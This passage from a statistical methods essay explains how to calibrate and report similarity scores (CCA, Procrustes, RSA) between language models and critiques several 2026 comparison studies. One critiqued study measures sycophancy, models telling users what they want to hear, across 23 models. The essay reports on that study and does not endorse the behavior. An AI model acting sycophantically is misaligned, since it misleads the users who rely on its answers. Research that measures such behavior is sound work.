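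The two papers' results for a chance-corrected version of centered kernel alignment also seem hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over shuffles is zero for every layer pair, and they find that calibration changes its trends with model size by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with capability falls from 0.65 to −0.01. One paper measures trends within families and the other across all models, which may explain some of the difference.

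Shi and colleagues did not test Procrustes, but its chance level also depends on how the variance is spread, so it can have the same problem. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layers in advance, or on separate stimuli, and then calibrating the score at those layers.

### Neighbors, spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same calibration, with 500 shuffles, on the same number of images and model pairs. To test whether the surviving agreement is really local, the paper compared minimum spanning trees as a global counterpart to neighbor overlap. A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ stimuli with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

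All 204 model pairs scored above the shuffled baseline on both measures, and both scores generally increased with model size. You et al. conclude that agreement about which stimuli are related extends to the global structure. But the spanning tree is weak evidence for this because it always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbor. Shi et al. found that such links make up about 88% of the links two models share. The two scores also ranked the model pairs almost identically in You et al.'s data, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

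The second result from You et al. bears more directly on Procrustes, which requires distances to match. They weighted each shared neighbor or spanning-tree link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. At a setting where a disagreement of about 1% lowers the weight to 0.37, calibrated agreement fell to 5.8% of its original value for neighbors and 5.5% for spanning trees. Any such weighting lowers the scores, but the trend with model size also weakened as the weighting became stricter. You et al. did not test CCA or Procrustes, but their finding is consistent with the weaker Procrustes trend after calibration.

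### Significance and strength

Even at that strict setting, all 204 pairs were significant for neighbors and 201 for spanning trees. A score can therefore clearly exceed the baseline even when little agreement remains. Gröger and colleagues also found all 204 pairs significant with their scores, most with $p\approx0.002$, the smallest value that 500 shuffles allow. A small p-value indicates that some relation exists, but that relation may be as trivial as prompt length. To rule out length, researchers can shuffle only among prompts of similar length, so that the baseline includes its effect.

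When $n\le d$, CCA on all coordinates can't distinguish the real pairs from shuffled ones. Every canonical correlation is 1 for both, so $p=1$ and the rescaled score is zero divided by zero. In practice, rounding errors can move the real score slightly above or below the shuffled ones and produce a meaningless p-value. In the simulations of Gröger and colleagues, mean CCA peaked near $n=d$ and then fell in proportion to $n/d$. Dividing by $d$ instead of by the number of pairs would produce the same fall without reducing overfitting. Procrustes can still distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones when $n\le d$. In the equal-variance example with 500 stimuli, an exact rotation scores 1 and its shuffled pairs score about 0.97, with very little variation.

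With enough stimuli for CCA, simple shuffling is valid only for the first canonical correlation. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, show that shuffling produces too many false positives for the later ones. Suppose a researcher runs CCA on 50 components and 500 stimuli, and ten correlations are real and nearly perfect. The eleventh is then the largest correlation among 40 unrelated components, about 0.53. In shuffled data, the eleventh largest correlation among 50 unrelated components is only about 0.43, so a chance correlation looks significant. To avoid this, Winkler and colleagues remove the earlier canonical variables before each test and shuffle only what remains.

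### Grouped stimuli

The p-value is valid only if every reordering is as likely as the real order when the models are unrelated. Tokens from the same sentence violate this condition. Shuffling them individually gives the chance level for independent tokens, which was 0.60 instead of 0.80 in the earlier example of 41,000 tokens.

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, either by exchanging whole groups or by reordering stimuli within each group. For example, with 500 prompts on 50 topics, exchanging whole topics tests whether the models are related at all. Reordering the ten prompts within each topic keeps any agreement about topics in the baseline, so a real score above that baseline shows that the models also agree about differences within topics. *Multimodal Imaging Brain Markers in Early Adolescence*, which uses CCA to relate brain scans to physical activity, reorders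 participants only within their school.

Exchanging whole sentences requires sentences of equal length, and it keeps first tokens paired with first tokens. If an outlier at the first token carries 90% of the variance in both models, the shuffled Procrustes score is also about 0.9 or higher, so comparing the real score with it avoids mistaking the outlier's effect for evidence of similarity. The number of groups limits how small $p$ can be. Four topics have only 24 possible orders, so $p$ cannot fall below about 0.04.

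Subtracting the effect of a nuisance variable such as prompt length creates a further dependence between rows, because the residuals must satisfy the constraints of the regression. Winkler and colleagues show that shuffling these residuals directly also inflates the false-positive rate. Before shuffling, they transform the residuals to a smaller set of rows that can be exchanged freely. The brain-imaging study used a similar method, which removed one row for each nuisance variable, and averaged the p-value over 1,000 random choices of rows, with 1,000 shuffles for each. The dependence is slight with one nuisance variable and 500 independent prompts, but it grows with the number of variables subtracted.

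## When an in-sample score is an upper bound, and how to report it

Researchers who know that a fitted score is too high often call it an upper bound on the similarity of two models. For the top canonical correlation, this is correct on average, and the held-out score is on average a lower bound. An upper bound can only support the claim that two models are *not* very similar, so evidence that they are similar has to come from the held-out score. When CCA returns a correlation of 1, the upper bound rules out no possible value, since no correlation can exceed 1.

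### Why the two scores bracket the population score

Let $\rho$ be the highest correlation that any pair of directions would reach with unlimited stimuli, and let $(w^*,v^*)$ be the pair that reaches it. CCA searches over all pairs of directions, including this one, so on any sample of $n$ stimuli the fitted pair $(\hat w,\hat v)$ does at least as well:

$$\operatorname{corr}_n(X\hat w,\,Y\hat v)\;\ge\;\operatorname{corr}_n(Xw^*,\,Yv^*).$$

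The pair on the right does not depend on the sample, so its sample correlation averages almost exactly $\rho$. For Gaussian data, the average is about $\rho(1-\rho^2)/2n$ below $\rho$, or 0.0004 for $\rho=0.5$ and 500 stimuli. The in-sample score therefore averages at least $\rho$, apart from this tiny error.

The held-out score averages at most $\rho$, as explained earlier, because no fixed pair of directions does better than $\rho$ in the population. Together,

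$$\mathbb E[r_{\text{out}}]\;\le\;\rho\;\lesssim\;\mathbb E[r_{\text{in}}].$$

The same argument applies to the Procrustes score, except that its denominator also varies from sample to sample, as explained earlier. It does not apply to the later canonical correlations taken individually. If two population correlations are both 0.5, sampling noise makes the two fitted values differ, and with many stimuli the smaller one averages below 0.5.

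The upper bound holds only if the fit searched every pair of directions. The lower bound holds for any fitted pair, including one from a truncated or ridge-penalized fit, as long as the researcher did not use the test stimuli to choose the pair.

### How wide the bracket is

Suppose a researcher runs CCA on $k$ components per model, one real correlation $\rho$ exists, and $c=k/(n-1)$ is well below $\rho^2$. The formula for inflated correlations given earlier puts the in-sample score too high by $c(1-\rho^2)/\rho$. The held-out score equals $\rho$ multiplied by the cosines of the two angles between the fitted and the true canonical variables. Each angle has a squared sine of about $c(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$, so the two cosines together lower the score by the same amount:

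$$\mathbb E[r_{\text{in}}]\approx\rho+\frac{c(1-\rho^2)}{\rho},\qquad \mathbb E[r_{\text{out}}]\approx\rho-\frac{c(1-\rho^2)}{\rho}.$$

With 2,000 independent stimuli, 20 components and a true correlation of 0.5, the two scores average about 0.515 and 0.485.

In simulations, the in-sample correlation also overestimated the true correlation, and the cross-validated one underestimated it by a similar amount. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) report this in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, which studies CCA as neuroscientists use it, to relate brain scans to behavior. They generated pairs of Gaussian datasets with 2 to 64 features each and a single known correlation between them, from 0.1 to 0.7.

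They also calculated how many samples a study needs for 90% power and at most 10% error in the correlation, the weights and related quantities. For a true correlation of 0.3, it needs about 50 samples per feature, counting the features of both datasets. The formula above gives nearly the same number. Two models with $k$ components each have $2k$ features in total, so 50 samples per feature means $c\approx0.01$, and the inflation is $0.01\cdot0.91/0.3\approx0.03$, or 10% of 0.3. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

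| True correlation | Stimuli for 10% inflation, $k=5$ | $k=50$ | All 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.3 | 510 | 5,100 | 414,000 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1,500 | 123,000 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 520 | 43,000 |

These are counts of independent stimuli, and they cover only the error in the top correlation. The figures for $k=5$ are rough because the formula assumes many dimensions. Helmer and colleagues note that a study with several real correlations probably needs more data than their simulations suggest.

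In the same paper, Helmer and colleagues reduced brain scans and behavioral measures to 100 principal components each, then ran CCA on subsamples of increasing size. As the samples grew, in-sample correlations fell and cross-validated ones generally rose, which narrowed the gap between them. The two met at about 0.5 in the UK Biobank, with 20,000 people, but remained clearly apart in the Human Connectome Project, with about 1,000. For 948 people and 100 components, the chance formula gives a top correlation of about 0.61 between unrelated datasets, so an in-sample score of 0.6 from a study of that size would be no evidence of a relation.

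### One sample can fall outside the bracket

The inequalities hold for averages over many samples, but in any one study both scores can be above the population score, or both below it. With 500 independent stimuli, five components and a true correlation of 0.5, the in-sample score averages about 0.515 but varies by about 0.03 from sample to sample. In about a third of such studies, the in-sample score is below the true correlation.

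Using more stimuli brings the in-sample score closer to the true value, but doesn't make it more likely to be an upper bound. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that for a fixed number of coordinates, the sample canonical correlations converge to the population ones, with random errors of order $1/\sqrt n$. The inflation shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. With 50,000 stimuli in the same example, the random error is about 20 times the inflation, so the in-sample score is below the true value nearly half the time.

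An upper bound that holds in most samples therefore needs a margin above the in-sample score. In the 500-stimulus example, an in-sample score of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.033 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.57 on the population value. The range between the held-out and in-sample scores is not a confidence interval, because its width depends on how much the errors in the two scores happen to differ.

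### When the upper bound is empty or wrong

With up to about $2d$ stimuli, CCA on all coordinates gives an upper bound of 1, which rules out no possible score. With slightly more stimuli, the bound is valid but too loose to be of much use. The 0.97 that Procrustes gave for unrelated models with 500 stimuli is also a valid bound that is too loose to be of much use.

When an in-sample score is at the chance level, the upper bound on the true correlation can be lower than the score itself. With 4,096 coordinates and 16,400 stimuli, true correlations from 0 to 0.58 all give the chance-level score of 0.87, as calculated earlier. A researcher who finds 0.87 can therefore report an upper bound of about 0.58, if the assumptions of the formula hold. Lowering that bound would take more data or a different method. Bykhovskaya and Gorin cite work by Johnstone and Onatski indicating that the sample canonical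 correlations of Gaussian data cannot reliably reveal a real correlation below this threshold.

In other cases, the in-sample score can be clearly below the similarity that the researcher wants to bound.

**Truncated and penalized fits.** The score from a fit on $k$ components is an upper bound only on the correlation available within those components. In the earlier example, truncation to 50 components discarded a deception direction from both models. If the models share that direction perfectly and nothing else, 500 prompts give a top correlation of about 0.6 within the 50 components by chance. It would be false to report that the models correlate at most at 0.6, because the population value for the full activations is 1. In the UK Biobank data, the estimated correlation rose as Helmer and colleagues kept more components, up to about 10 behavioral and 20 to 40 imaging components. Inflation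 was small with 20,000 people, so the increase probably came mainly from real correlations that stronger truncation had removed.

A ridge penalty has a similar effect. The correlation between the ridge-fitted projections can be below the population maximum, even when it is computed without the penalty.

Random measurement noise lowers the population score. If noise makes up 36% of the variance of the best projection in each model, and the two models' noise is independent, a true correlation of 0.9 becomes $0.9\cdot0.64\approx0.58$. Adding stimuli doesn't correct this, because the in-sample score converges to 0.58. Such noise is usually small in language-model activations, but it matters when researchers compare models with brain recordings or use activations from answers that each model generated by random sampling.

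**Missing coordinates.** Leaving out coordinates can also lower the population value for CCA but never raise it, because any direction in the remaining coordinates is also available in the full set. Brain recordings commonly have this problem. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, analyze it for a version of CCA that uses ten components per system. When few neurons are recorded, the leading components of the recordings differ in direction from those of the full population. The components of two similar systems then overlap less than they should, and the score is too low.

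Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the size of this effect for centered kernel alignment, after the standard correction for a limited number of stimuli. The expected score is approximately the true score multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\big(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{q_X}\big)\big(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q_Y}\big)}},$$

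where $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the effective dimensionalities of the full populations. In one of their simulated settings, two perfectly aligned populations have an effective dimensionality of 300. With 200 neurons recorded from each, the formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1.

Some language-model studies use only a random subset of the coordinates, to save computation or to give models of different widths the same number of dimensions. If the effective dimensionality is 50 and a study keeps 128 coordinates of each model, the formula gives a factor of 0.72. Without the correction for limited stimuli, the score is also biased upward, so it may be too high or too low.

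Both papers propose corrections. Kang and colleagues assume that the variances of the full population's components follow a power law, estimate its steepness from the recordings, and use it to infer the overlap of the full populations. This recovers only the leading components because the others are too distorted. Chun and colleagues remove the terms that cause the bias, in which a neuron is multiplied by itself. Using every coordinate avoids the problem.

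CCA and Procrustes measure only linear correspondence, so a low in-sample score does not rule out a close nonlinear relation. Suppose one model has a direction for sentiment, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and another has a direction for emotional intensity, which equals the absolute value of sentiment. Sentiment then determines intensity completely, but their linear correlation is zero if positive and negative stimuli are equally common and equally strong.

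**Narrow stimulus sets.** A score bounds similarity only for the distribution of stimuli in the fit. Take two projections that correlate at 0.8 over varied text and have a linear relation with constant noise. If a study selects stimuli for which the first projection varies only half as much, the correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.8\cdot0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2+0.8^2\cdot0.5^2}}\approx0.55 .$$

A study of the narrow set could correctly report a bound near 0.55, but that bound would be wrong for ordinary text.

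For CCA, truncation, penalties, independent noise and missing coordinates all lower the held-out score further, so it remains a lower bound. It is therefore a safer basis for general claims than the in-sample score. It is still specific to the stimuli, and a shared nuisance variable such as prompt length can raise it.

### What to report

The following table lists what a reader needs to judge a fitted score. The entries come from an invented study with 5,000 prompts, ten on each of 500 topics.

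| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Stimuli in the fit, $n$ | 4,000 prompts on 400 topics |
| Effective $n$ | About 2,000, assuming a within-topic correlation of one third in both models |
| Hidden dimension $d$ | 4,096 in both models |
| Truncation rank $k$ and its rule | 20, one component per 100 independent stimuli |
| Variance kept | 71% and 68% |
| Ridge penalty | None |
| Unit of the split | Whole topics, with 100 topics held out |
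| Choice of layers | Layer 20 of 32 in both models, fixed in advance |
| Score | Top canonical correlation |
| In-sample score | 0.52, standard error 0.02 |
| Held-out score | 0.47, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Shuffled-pairs score | 0.19 on average and 0.21 at the 95th percentile, over 500 shuffles of whole topics |

Without $n$, $k$ and $d$, readers can't tell how high a score to expect by chance. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 canonical correlations between brain and behavioral measures from 31 publications, most of which had fewer than ten samples per feature. The number of samples per feature alone accounted for 83% of the variance in the reported correlations, although the studies used many different datasets and types of measurement. Most of the reported correlations were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

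The researcher must compute the held-out interval by resampling whole groups. With the map frozen, they draw 100 test topics with replacement from the 100 available, recompute the held-out score, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. Like the standard errors given earlier, it assumes a fixed map, and the researcher should state this in the report.

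Refitting CCA on stimuli drawn with replacement gives a misleading interval for the in-sample score. A resample of 500 prompts contains only about 316 different ones, so the map overfits more than it did on the original sample, and the resampled scores are too high. The jackknife, which refits CCA with one topic left out at a time, avoids the duplicates. Neither method helps when CCA is saturated, because every refit returns exactly 1 and the interval has zero width even though the data contain no information about the score.

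Studies that use the fitted directions, for example to transfer a concept, should also report how stable those directions are. Helmer and colleagues repeatedly fitted CCA on two non-overlapping groups of people and compared the weight vectors. In the Human Connectome Project data, the relation was significant in a permutation test, but the weights from the two groups had little in common. In the UK Biobank data, the weights were nearly the same.

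Stable directions can still be wrong. Helmer and colleagues found that partial least squares, which maximizes covariance instead of correlation, gave fairly stable weights from small samples even when they were far from the true weights. The weights were close to the first principal component, which varies little from sample to sample. CCA with a strong ridge penalty also favors covariance, so its directions can be stable for the same reason. Comparing them with the leading principal components would show whether this has happened.

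### Wording for three situations

The sentences below show how to report a result, each paired with a version that claims too much. The second row uses the invented study from the checklist.

| Situation | What the result supports | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, 4,096 coordinates, no split | "CCA on all coordinates gave correlations of 1, as it would for any two models with this many prompts, so we draw no conclusion from it." | "The two models are almost perfectly aligned (CCA = 1.00)." |
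| In-sample and held-out scores on 20 components | "Within the 20 leading components, the top canonical correlation was 0.52 on the fitting prompts and 0.47 on new topics (95% interval 0.40 to 0.54), compared with 0.19 for shuffled topics." | "The true alignment of the models lies between 0.47 and 0.52." |
| 100,000 independent passages, 768 coordinates, no split | "On English web text, the most strongly correlated pair of directions had an in-sample correlation of 0.90, of which we estimate that fitting added about 0.002." | "The models share 90% of their representation of language." |

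In the first situation, reporting "an alignment of at most 1" as a finding would also be misleading, because every correlation is at most 1. If the team had used Procrustes and obtained 0.98, it could report that score next to the shuffled one, for example 0.97. Comparing the two could test whether the models are related at all, but it would not give a reliable estimate of how similar they are.

The overclaim in the second row presents the two scores as the ends of a confidence interval. It also leaves out the restriction to 20 components, although the models may share strongly correlated directions outside those components.

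The third study can rely on its in-sample score because it has about 130 independent stimuli per coordinate. The chance level is 0.17, and the inflation formula gives $0.0077\cdot0.19/0.9\approx0.002$. This estimate assumes that the passages are independent, so a held-out score would still be a useful check, and the study has enough data to set some aside for it. The overclaim comes from misinterpreting the score. A top correlation describes only one pair of directions, so the models could be unrelated in the other 767.

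### Whether to leave out the in-sample score

Some researchers would prefer, with good reason, to report only held-out scores, as is usual for classifier accuracy. Readers tend to remember and repeat the largest number in a paper, whatever qualification comes with it. An in-sample score also can't support a claim of similarity, which is the kind of claim most language-model comparisons are meant to support. The survey of brain studies shows that in-sample correlations that mostly measure sample size can become common throughout a literature.

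However, a held-out score also has error, and reported alone it can make similar models look different. The exact rotation that scored 0.12 on new stimuli is an extreme case. A reader who sees only that score may conclude that the models are nearly unrelated. Reporting the in-sample score of 1 and the shuffled score of 0.97 beside it shows that the data can't determine whether the models are similar.

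The in-sample score is also the stronger evidence when a study claims that two models differ. Suppose a team keeps five components, uses 500 independent prompts, and gets a held-out correlation of 0.05. That score alone can't rule out a strong linear relation, because the fit may have missed it. But if the in-sample correlation is only 0.21, about the chance level, the team can rule one out within the five components, because even the best pair of directions in them can have only a weak correlation.

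Publishing the in-sample score with $n$ and $k$ also lets others reanalyze the result. Helmer and colleagues did this for the published brain studies. For each study, they simulated datasets of the same size with true correlations from 0 to 0.99, kept the datasets whose in-sample correlation matched the published one, and used them to estimate the likely error in the weights. Readers can do the same for a comparison of language models, although simulations with only one true correlation may fit two language models poorly.

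On balance, the in-sample score belongs in the results table beside the held-out and shuffled scores, but not in the abstract or the main claim. If a paper has room for only one score, it should report the held-out one. A saturated CCA score should be left out of the table, because it is uninformative and can mislead. The paper can instead state in a sentence that the fit was saturated.

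## Checking published comparisons of language models

Four 2026 comparisons of language models all avoid reporting an in-sample score for a full-width map fitted on a few hundred prompts. Two run CCA on a small number of components, one scores its maps on separate stimuli, and one fits no map. Their scores are still easy to misread, mostly because of how the researchers chose the components, the stimuli or the summary.

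### Ten dimensions chosen with concept labels

Yuan and Su claim that five language models converge on a universal subspace for reasoning. To find it in each model, they average the activations for each of 18 concepts over its 18 stimuli and keep the ten leading principal components of the averages. They then project all 324 stimuli onto each model's ten components and run CCA on the projections. The mean canonical correlation is 0.92 for the two Qwen models and between 0.79 and 0.90 for the other nine pairs.

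These are in-sample scores, and the paper gives no held-out or shuffled CCA to compare them with. The claim of higher agreement within a model family rests on the single Qwen pair. The next highest score, 0.90, is for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The results table lists them as different families, although the description of the models puts them in the same family.

The 18 stimuli for each concept resemble one another, and the chance level depends on how similar they are. If all 324 stimuli were independent, the chance formulas would give a mean correlation of only 0.15 for unrelated models compared on ten components.

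| Similarity within a concept | Effective number of stimuli | Top correlation by chance | Mean correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of 0.5 in both models | 62 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| All 18 stimuli coincide | 18 | 1 | 0.70 |

Yuan and Su extract the subspace using the concept labels of the same stimuli, which pushes their comparison toward the bottom row. Suppose both models' activations were noise with equal variance in 4,096 directions. Each stimulus contributes one eighteenth of its own concept's average, so its inner product with that average is about $4096/18\approx228$. Its inner product with another concept's average is typically about 15. The extracted components are combinations of the averages, so projecting onto them moves the 18 stimuli for each concept close together. About 93% of the variance in the ten dimensions then lies between concepts,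 even though the activations contain no information about the concepts.

Both models have the same labels, so CCA finds the same 18 clusters in each. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of noise would be about 0.65, or about 0.2 if the noise were confined to 50 directions. Real activations probably fall between these cases, so the formula for 324 independent stimuli gives too low a chance level, but the correct level is unknown.

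To find out how much the labels contribute, researchers can shuffle one model's 324 activation vectors, leave the list of labels unchanged, and repeat both the extraction and CCA. To find out whether the models arrange the concepts alike, they can swap whole concepts in one model, so that, for example, the stimuli for modus ponens in one are paired with those for set intersection in the other. Two models that separate all 18 concepts perfectly but arrange them in unrelated ways would have a mean correlation of about 0.70, so a score of 0.79 is only about 0.09 higher than unrelated arrangements would produce.

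Another measure in the paper gives better evidence. Yuan and Su compute the distances between the 18 concept averages in each model's subspace, then correlate those distances between models without fitting a map. The correlations range from 0.77 to 0.93, and each is within 0.02 of the CCA score for the same pair. If the models arranged the concepts in unrelated ways, the correlations would average about zero, so the arrangements do appear to be similar.

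That similarity could come from the wording. The arithmetic prompts contain numbers and the logic prompts contain words such as "if" and "therefore", so any two models might group the concepts by vocabulary. The balanced design does rule out prompt form as an explanation, because every concept's average includes the same six forms equally.

Yuan and Su also test the subspace on held-out concepts. They extract it from 9, 12 or 15 concepts and measure how well it separates the others, using ten random splits for each number. In the three models tabulated, the similarity between held-out stimuli in the subspace correlates with concept membership at 0.28 to 0.42. A subspace fitted to noise would give correlations near zero, so the extracted directions capture real structure in each model.

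The held-out classifier results are harder to interpret because the paper does not say whether the classifier chose among all 18 concepts or only the held-out ones. Accuracy is between 38% and 45% with three held-out concepts and between 29% and 36% with nine. The paper compares these results with a chance level of 5.6%, which applies to choosing among all 18 concepts. If the classifier chose only among the held-out ones, chance would be 33% with three concepts and 11% with nine.

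Each of these held-out tests uses only one model, so none of them shows whether the match between two models extends to new concepts. To test that, researchers could extract both subspaces and fit CCA on 12 concepts, then hold the subspaces and the CCA fit fixed and compute the correlations on the other six. Gorbett and Jana used a complete split of this kind for their SVCCA comparison. With only six test concepts, the result would be imprecise, so researchers would need to repeat the test over many splits. Without such a test, the results support a similar arrangement of these 18 concepts in the five models, but not a universal subspace for reasoning.

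### Why a first correlation of 0.97 says little

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses labels to select the units it compares, but has far more stimuli. It examines how training changes two unwanted behaviors, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The comparison across models covers sycophancy in 23 models, and the paper concludes that most pairs share a strongly transferable leading direction.

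For each model, Wang and colleagues train a sparse classifier to distinguish sycophantic responses from others and keep the 42 to 101 internal units it associates with sycophancy. They run PCA on those units, keep enough components to cover 90% of the variance, and apply CCA to each pair of models. They do this once with the units' activations and once with an estimate of how much each unit contributes to its layer's output. As a control, they repeat the comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units.

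| Score, averaged over model pairs | Activations, selected units | Activations, random units | Contributions, selected units | Contributions, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.367 | 0.974 | 0.317 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |

The paper's appendix calls these descriptive scores on the matched examples, so they appear to be in-sample. However, overfitting in the CCA step adds little to them. Each analysis uses 6,678 examples, and the activation comparison keeps 2 to 22 components per model. With 22 components in both models, chance would give a first correlation of 0.11 and a mean correlation of 0.05. If the examples carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, chance would still give a first correlation of only 0.29.

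The first correlation is nevertheless the least informative number in the table, because the selection of units almost guarantees that it will be high. Suppose that in each model some combination of the selected units correlates at 0.97 with the sycophancy label, and that the two models' errors are unrelated. The two combinations then correlate with each other at $0.97^2\approx0.94$. CCA searches over all combinations, so its first correlation must be at least that high. This would happen even if the models detected sycophancy in different ways, or if both relied on a phrase such as "you're right". The first correlation is therefore mainly evidence that the classifier found predictive units in both models.

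A score this close to 1 also leaves little room to distinguish between pairs of models. The mean correlation for activations does distinguish them: it is 0.754 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.627 within a family and 0.480 across families.

But the mean correlation depends on how many components the 90% rule keeps. For each pair, CCA returns as many correlations as the smaller set has components. A pair with the average scores for activations would have a first correlation of 0.938 and a mean of 0.515. If it had two correlations, the second would be only 0.09. If it had eight, the other seven would average 0.45, which indicates much broader agreement. The rule keeps two components for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the averages combine pairs with few correlations and pairs with many.

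This makes the result for contributions stronger than the result for activations. In the eight models for which the paper compares the two, the contribution analysis keeps 12 to 38 components and the activation analysis keeps 2 to 22. The mean is higher for contributions even though it usually includes more correlations.

The random-unit control shows how much of the similarity is specific to the selected units. Random units score well above the level overfitting would produce. Even if all 60 or so counted as components, chance would give a first correlation of 0.19 and a mean of 0.08. The rest of the random units' correlation is real, because both models process the same text. Beating random units is therefore a stricter test than beating shuffled pairs, and the selected units clearly pass it on the first correlation.

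The code divides each unit's contribution by the size of its layer's total output, so all the contributions in a layer rise and fall together when that output varies. This could create a correlation between models, but the random units in the control would show it too, and their first correlation is only 0.317.

Comparing the mean correlation of selected units with that of random units may be unfair. Both sets have the same number of units, but random units probably vary more independently and need more components to reach 90% of the variance. Their mean would then include more weak correlations. Reporting the first five correlations for every pair with at least five components, for both selected and random units, would make the comparison fair.

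The paper lists another useful control: permuting the behavior labels before selecting the units. A comparison between two models must use the same permuted labels for both. Otherwise, the control would miss any similarity that comes from fitting the same labels twice.

The CCA results support the claim that units chosen for predicting sycophancy in different models share one strong direction, and probably some weaker ones. They don't show that this direction represents sycophancy rather than a shared cue in the text. The paper's main conclusion is that supervised fine-tuning changes these subspaces more than preference training does. Average overlap with the original subspace is 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after preference training. This conclusion doesn't depend on CCA, because Wang and colleagues compare versions of one model in the same coordinates and so need no fitted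 map.

### Held-out maps that disagree with a score that fits no map

Wu and Khosla score their Procrustes and linear maps on held-out stimuli, so unrelated models would score zero on average. They also use representational similarity analysis (RSA), the comparison of distances between sentences described earlier, which doesn't fit a map. Their main claim is that 16 language models agree strongly on the overall arrangement of sentences but much less on which sentences are close neighbors.

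The paper leaves out several details that readers need to interpret the map scores. It does not give the split size, the number of folds or any ridge penalty, and it does not mention truncation. It leaves the hidden dimensions to a later code release. According to the models' public configurations, BERT-base has 768 coordinates and Llama-2-7B has 4,096. The paper defines Procrustes only for models of equal dimension and does not explain how it handles the many pairs whose dimensions differ.

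These details matter because most experiments that use maps have only 750 sentences or pairs per condition. A 4,096-dimensional rotation fitted on fewer than 750 stimuli is likely to score too low on new ones. An unpenalized linear map from BERT-base would be near its peak test error if most of the 750 sentences were used to fit it, because the number of stimuli would then be close to the number of coordinates.

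Comparing scores between two sets of sentences is risky because the scores can differ even if the models are equally similar on both sets. If one set's activations spread over more directions, the map generalizes less well from the same number of stimuli, and the score is lower. Wu and Khosla's test with altered sentences largely avoids this problem because it applies the same frozen map to the original and altered versions.

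That test gives consistent results across all three measures. Changing the logic of a sentence, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowers the RSA score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who does what to whom has almost no effect. The maps rank the changes in the same order. Part of the contrast may come from vocabulary, because the logical change replaces words while the swap only reorders them, and the study averages activations over all the words in a sentence. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect of the logical change grows through the middle layers, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. They also acknowledge that their changes may alter several properties at once.

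The measures disagree in other comparisons. Each sentence group in the table has 50 sentences that share one property, such as meaning or discourse context.

| Comparison | RSA | Procrustes and linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that differ only in the entities named, compared with varied sentences | Slightly lower (0.44 against 0.48) | As high or higher |
| Sentences from one discourse context, compared with varied sentences | Slightly lower (0.46 against 0.48) | Much lower |
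| Scrambling the words in one model's input | Falls from 0.47 to 0.22 | Falls less |
| Varied sentences, from early to late layers | Declines overall | Rises through the middle layers |

Near-duplicates may explain part of the disagreement. If Wu and Khosla split each group of 50 sentences into a fitting part and a test part, the map for a same-meaning group would be fitted to paraphrases of its test sentences, and the map for a group whose sentences differ only in a name would be fitted to near-copies. This would raise the map scores for those groups but not the RSA scores. Holding out whole groups would show whether this happened.

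Neither overfitting nor a poor split can explain the low scores for sentences that share a syntactic form, because their scores are also lowest under RSA, which fits no map. The paper's error bars are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the model pairs were independent, when each of the 16 models appears in 15 of the 120 pairs.

Wu and Khosla also provide a useful baseline with lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. The RSA between models is still 0.31 on these lists, compared with 0.38 on lists of real words and about 0.48 on sentences with one word replaced by a made-up one. Much of the agreement on ordinary sentences may therefore come from features such as length, spelling or tokenization, so 0.31 is a better baseline than zero for judging an RSA of 0.48.

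The claim about close neighbors is based on a version of RSA that counts only nearby pairs of sentences. The score is about 0.10 for the smallest neighborhoods, which contain 0.5% of the sentences, and 0.53 over all pairs. Part of this gap would appear even if the models agreed equally well at every distance, because nearby pairs differ little in distance and the same amount of random disagreement therefore lowers their correlation more. To check this, researchers could add noise to one model's distances until the overall score falls to 0.53, then compute the score for the smallest neighborhoods. If that score also fell to about 0.10, the gap would not show that models differ more in their local structure.

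The results support moderate agreement between models on English sentences, and less agreement when the sentences share a syntactic form. The missing details make the absolute map scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for the comparison between original and altered sentences.

### Comparing emotion vectors without a map

A study can avoid fitting a map by comparing only the relations between concepts. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) does this for 21 emotion categories, including neutral, in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and hidden dimensions from 1,152 to 4,096. The paper claims that five of the six model families arrange the emotions in nearly the same way.

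For each of 21 emotions, Jeong averages a model's activations over several short passages, then subtracts the mean of the 21 averages. Jeong computes the cosine between the resulting vectors for each of the 210 pairs of emotions, and correlates the ranks of these cosines in one model with those in another. Among the instruction-tuned models of the five families, the correlations range from 0.742 to 0.919, with a mean of 0.834.

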